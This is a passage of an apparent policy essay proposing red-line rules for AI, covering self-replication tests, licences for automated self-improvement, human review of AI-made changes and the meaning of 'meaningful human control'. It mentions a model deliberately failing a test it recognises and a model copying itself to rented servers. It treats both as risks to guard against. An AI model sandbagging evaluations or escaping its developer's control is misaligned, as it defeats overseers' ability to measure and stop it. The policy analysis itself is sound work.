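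The replication test needs 300 attempts because a model that succeeds 3% of the time still has about a 5% chance of failing 100 in a row (0.97^100 is about 0.05). After 300 straight failures, testers can be about 95% confident that the success rate is below 1%. This assumes that the attempts are independent and that the model is trying to succeed. Testers would have to train it to try, because a model that recognised the test could fail on purpose.

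Some models already on sale might fail this test. Governments should check before they adopt the line, because developers would press for an immediate revision if most of them had already crossed it. The limits would also need the safety margin calculated earlier.

The licence deals with the loophole for authorised self-improvement, because a manager's approval is no longer enough above a certain pace. METR estimated that progress had roughly doubled, so Anthropic might need a licence now. The factor of two is still arbitrary, and its main advantage is that one developer already uses it. The licence makes this part of the redraft a tripwire, whereas the part on replication is a red line in the strict sense.

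If a model must stay offline until the authority acts, a slow or hostile authority could ruin a company by doing nothing. The developer should therefore be able to go to court once the 30 days are over.

### Four hard cases

When the organisers announced the Global Call, one reader objected that its wording might cover evolutionary algorithms. These programs keep a collection of candidate solutions to a problem, copy the best ones with small random changes, and repeat this many times, so the candidates replicate and improve without anyone approving each copy. NASA used one to design an antenna for three small satellites that flew in 2006. The redraft clearly permits the antenna program, because it is not a general-purpose model and stays on the computers assigned to it.

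AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in 2025, is a harder case. It used Gemini models to propose changes to code and kept the changes that worked best. One of them cut Gemini's own training time by 1%. Lawyers could argue about whether 1% is significant under the Global Call's wording. The redraft applies regardless of the size of the gain. Google could let the program try thousands of variants, but a person would have to examine the winning one before the company used it to train a model.

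The same rule permits the routine use of AI to write training code. Most of the researchers Field and colleagues interviewed expected automation to advance gradually. AI tools would first make researchers faster, then take over parts of projects under human direction, and finally run whole research cycles alone. The redraft allows the first two stages but would block the third, because nobody would be examining the changes any more. One professor predicted that "the human will become the bottleneck" and that companies would try to remove people from the process. The redraft would require people to stay in the process, even though this would slow developers' progress.

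A person who approves every step without reading it would satisfy the Global Call's wording, at least on a literal reading. Under the redraft, the records could show that the person hadn't read the steps. Suppose AI agents propose 2,000 changes a day and each takes 15 minutes to understand. Examining them all would take 500 hours, which is a full day's work for more than 60 people. A single reviewer who approved all 2,000 in eight hours would have spent an average of about 14 seconds on each.

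Less blatant cases need another check. Airport security services insert fake images of weapons into X-ray scans to see whether staff notice. Evaluators could likewise slip faulty changes into the queue and count how many the reviewers catch. Busy reviewers will also ask another AI system to summarise the changes, and if the summary leaves out a flaw, they may approve the change in good faith. No wording can solve this problem, but planting faulty changes would help.

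The last case is a model that a company uses only internally. When researchers told Field and colleagues why they expected such models, their most common reasons were that companies would want to preserve a lead over competitors (12 interviews) and save scarce computing power (10 interviews). "Deployment" often means release, so a company might argue that the Global Call's ban on deployment does not apply to such a model once it exists. The redraft rules out that argument by naming internal use. The company could still hide the model, and the authority would need the inspection methods described earlier to find it.

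### "Meaningful human control"

The redraft specifies what a person has to do and avoids the phrase "meaningful human control". The Global Call uses the phrase without defining it, and its meaning shifts. In the call itself, it means people's ability to steer AI in general. In the example on autonomous weapons, it means control over a decision to kill someone. In the termination principle, it means an operator's control over a single system. A soldier who can abort a drone strike has control in the narrower senses but no influence over where AI is heading.

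Governments can use the same word for years before they discover that they disagree about what it means. In the 1960s Israel promised not to be the first to "introduce" nuclear weapons to the Middle East. During talks about fighter aircraft in 1968, American officials said that possessing such weapons would break the promise. Israel's ambassador, Yitzhak Rabin, thought that a weapon had not been introduced unless it had been tested or announced.

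The United States and China already describe human control differently. The Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. In UN talks, China has listed five features of unacceptable autonomous weapons: they are lethal, work without human intervention throughout a task, cannot be stopped, kill indiscriminately, and can extend their own abilities by learning. If a weapon must have all five to be unacceptable, nearly any weapon that can be stopped is allowed.

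This difficulty is behind Tianjiao Jiang's September 2026 proposal that the United States and China define "meaningful human control" together. According to The Straits Times, Jiang also worries that one country's defensive AI might respond automatically to suspicious activity and that the other might take the response for an attack. Suppose an officer approved the software's general instructions a month earlier and can switch it off at any time. An American official could argue that the software is under human control because the officer exercised judgement when approving the instructions, and a Chinese official could argue the same because of the off switch. Each might accept this arrangement in their own country's software and still call the other country's uncontrolled.

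For each kind of decision, a useful definition would specify what the person must know, how long they have to decide and what they can stop. It could let software block an intruder automatically but require a person to approve any attack on a foreign computer. For nuclear weapons, it could require officers to see the original sensor data as well as the AI system's recommendation.

Even choosing the negotiators would take some work. In China, the foreign ministry's arms control department is formally responsible for AI, while in Washington responsibility is spread across the National Security Council, the State Department, the Pentagon and other agencies. A vague phrase can still help start negotiations. Biden and Xi might not have agreed on anything in 2024 if they had first had to define "control". But neither country should rely on such a phrase in a crisis until both have agreed on what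 it means.

### Two purpose clauses

The purpose clause of the redraft could name loss of control:

"The purpose of this rule is to ensure that people can always direct, correct and shut down AI systems."

Or it could name extinction:

"The purpose of this rule is to prevent AI systems from causing human extinction."

Most of the redraft stays the same under either clause, including who must comply, what the line forbids, the stages it covers and who judges. The items that involve a degree of caution would change:

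| Item | Loss of control | Extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Replication test | 300 failures in a row, which suggests a success rate below 1% | 3,000 failures in a row, which suggests a rate below 0.1% |
| Pace of AI progress | The limit applies to the best estimate | The limit applies to the top of the range |
| Return of a disconnected model | Once the developer shows that it can reliably stop the model | Only if the authority also finds the remaining risk of extinction negligible |
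| Exception for tests | Sealed networks | Only networks with no physical connection to any other |
| Relaxing a test | Six months' notice | Longer notice and a vote by member states |

It can make a large difference whether a limit applies to the best estimate or to the top of the range. The top of METR's range for the pace of progress was 1.5 times its best estimate. If later estimates are equally uncertain, a limit of 2 on the top of the range takes effect once the best estimate reaches about 1.3.

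However, naming extinction does not always make the rule stricter. Suppose a model copies itself to a dozen rented servers before its developer stops it. Under the extinction clause, the developer could argue that a model on a dozen servers could never have killed everyone, so the incident falls outside the rule's purpose. The developer could not use this defence under the clause on loss of control. That clause also covers a future in which people survive but no longer decide anything important.

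A combined clause would avoid both weaknesses. It could state that people must always be able to direct, correct and shut down AI systems because losing this ability could lead to human extinction. If some governments reject the reference to extinction, negotiators can delete it and keep the stricter numbers. A test with 3,000 attempts binds developers whether or not the reason is given. But without the reason, officials who revise the test ten years later may not know why it is so demanding, and will be more likely to relax it.

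### Short rules and detailed tests

"No AI system may copy itself without permission" is easy to remember, and rivals can hold each other to it for the reasons Schelling gave, but it is not specific enough for a tester to know what to do. The redraft is specific enough, but few ministers would read all of it, and someone would have a reason to bargain over each number in it.

Detailed measures can also distract officials from what worries them. Lebovic (2016) argues that the metrics policymakers use for Iran's nuclear programme are bound to mislead them, because the central problem is what Iran intends. In the Cold War, American officials likewise paid more attention to Soviet capabilities and treaty loopholes than to Soviet motives. An AI authority could make the same mistake by counting replication attempts while a company quietly fired the people who reviewed its models' changes.

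Numbers also go out of date. One former researcher at a frontier company told Field and colleagues that fixed red lines are "too rigid for a technology that's changing this fast". That is a good objection to putting test scores in a treaty that takes years to amend, but a weaker objection to the short rule, which does not depend on any particular test.

The Chemical Weapons Convention combines a short rule with a detailed list. It bans any toxic chemical intended for use as a weapon. A separate annex lists particular substances that members must declare and open to inspection. Novichok nerve agents were not on the list when attackers used one in Salisbury, England, in 2018, but the general ban already covered them. Members added them to the list the following year.

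An AI treaty could likewise contain the one-sentence rule and leave the tests to an annex that the authority can revise. The treaty would have to state that the rule takes priority over the tests. If a model passes all 300 test attempts and later copies itself to a stranger's server, its developer has still broken the rule. Developers would object that they could never be sure of complying. A fair answer would be to reduce the penalty for a developer that ran every test honestly and reported the escape at once, but still require it to take the model offline.
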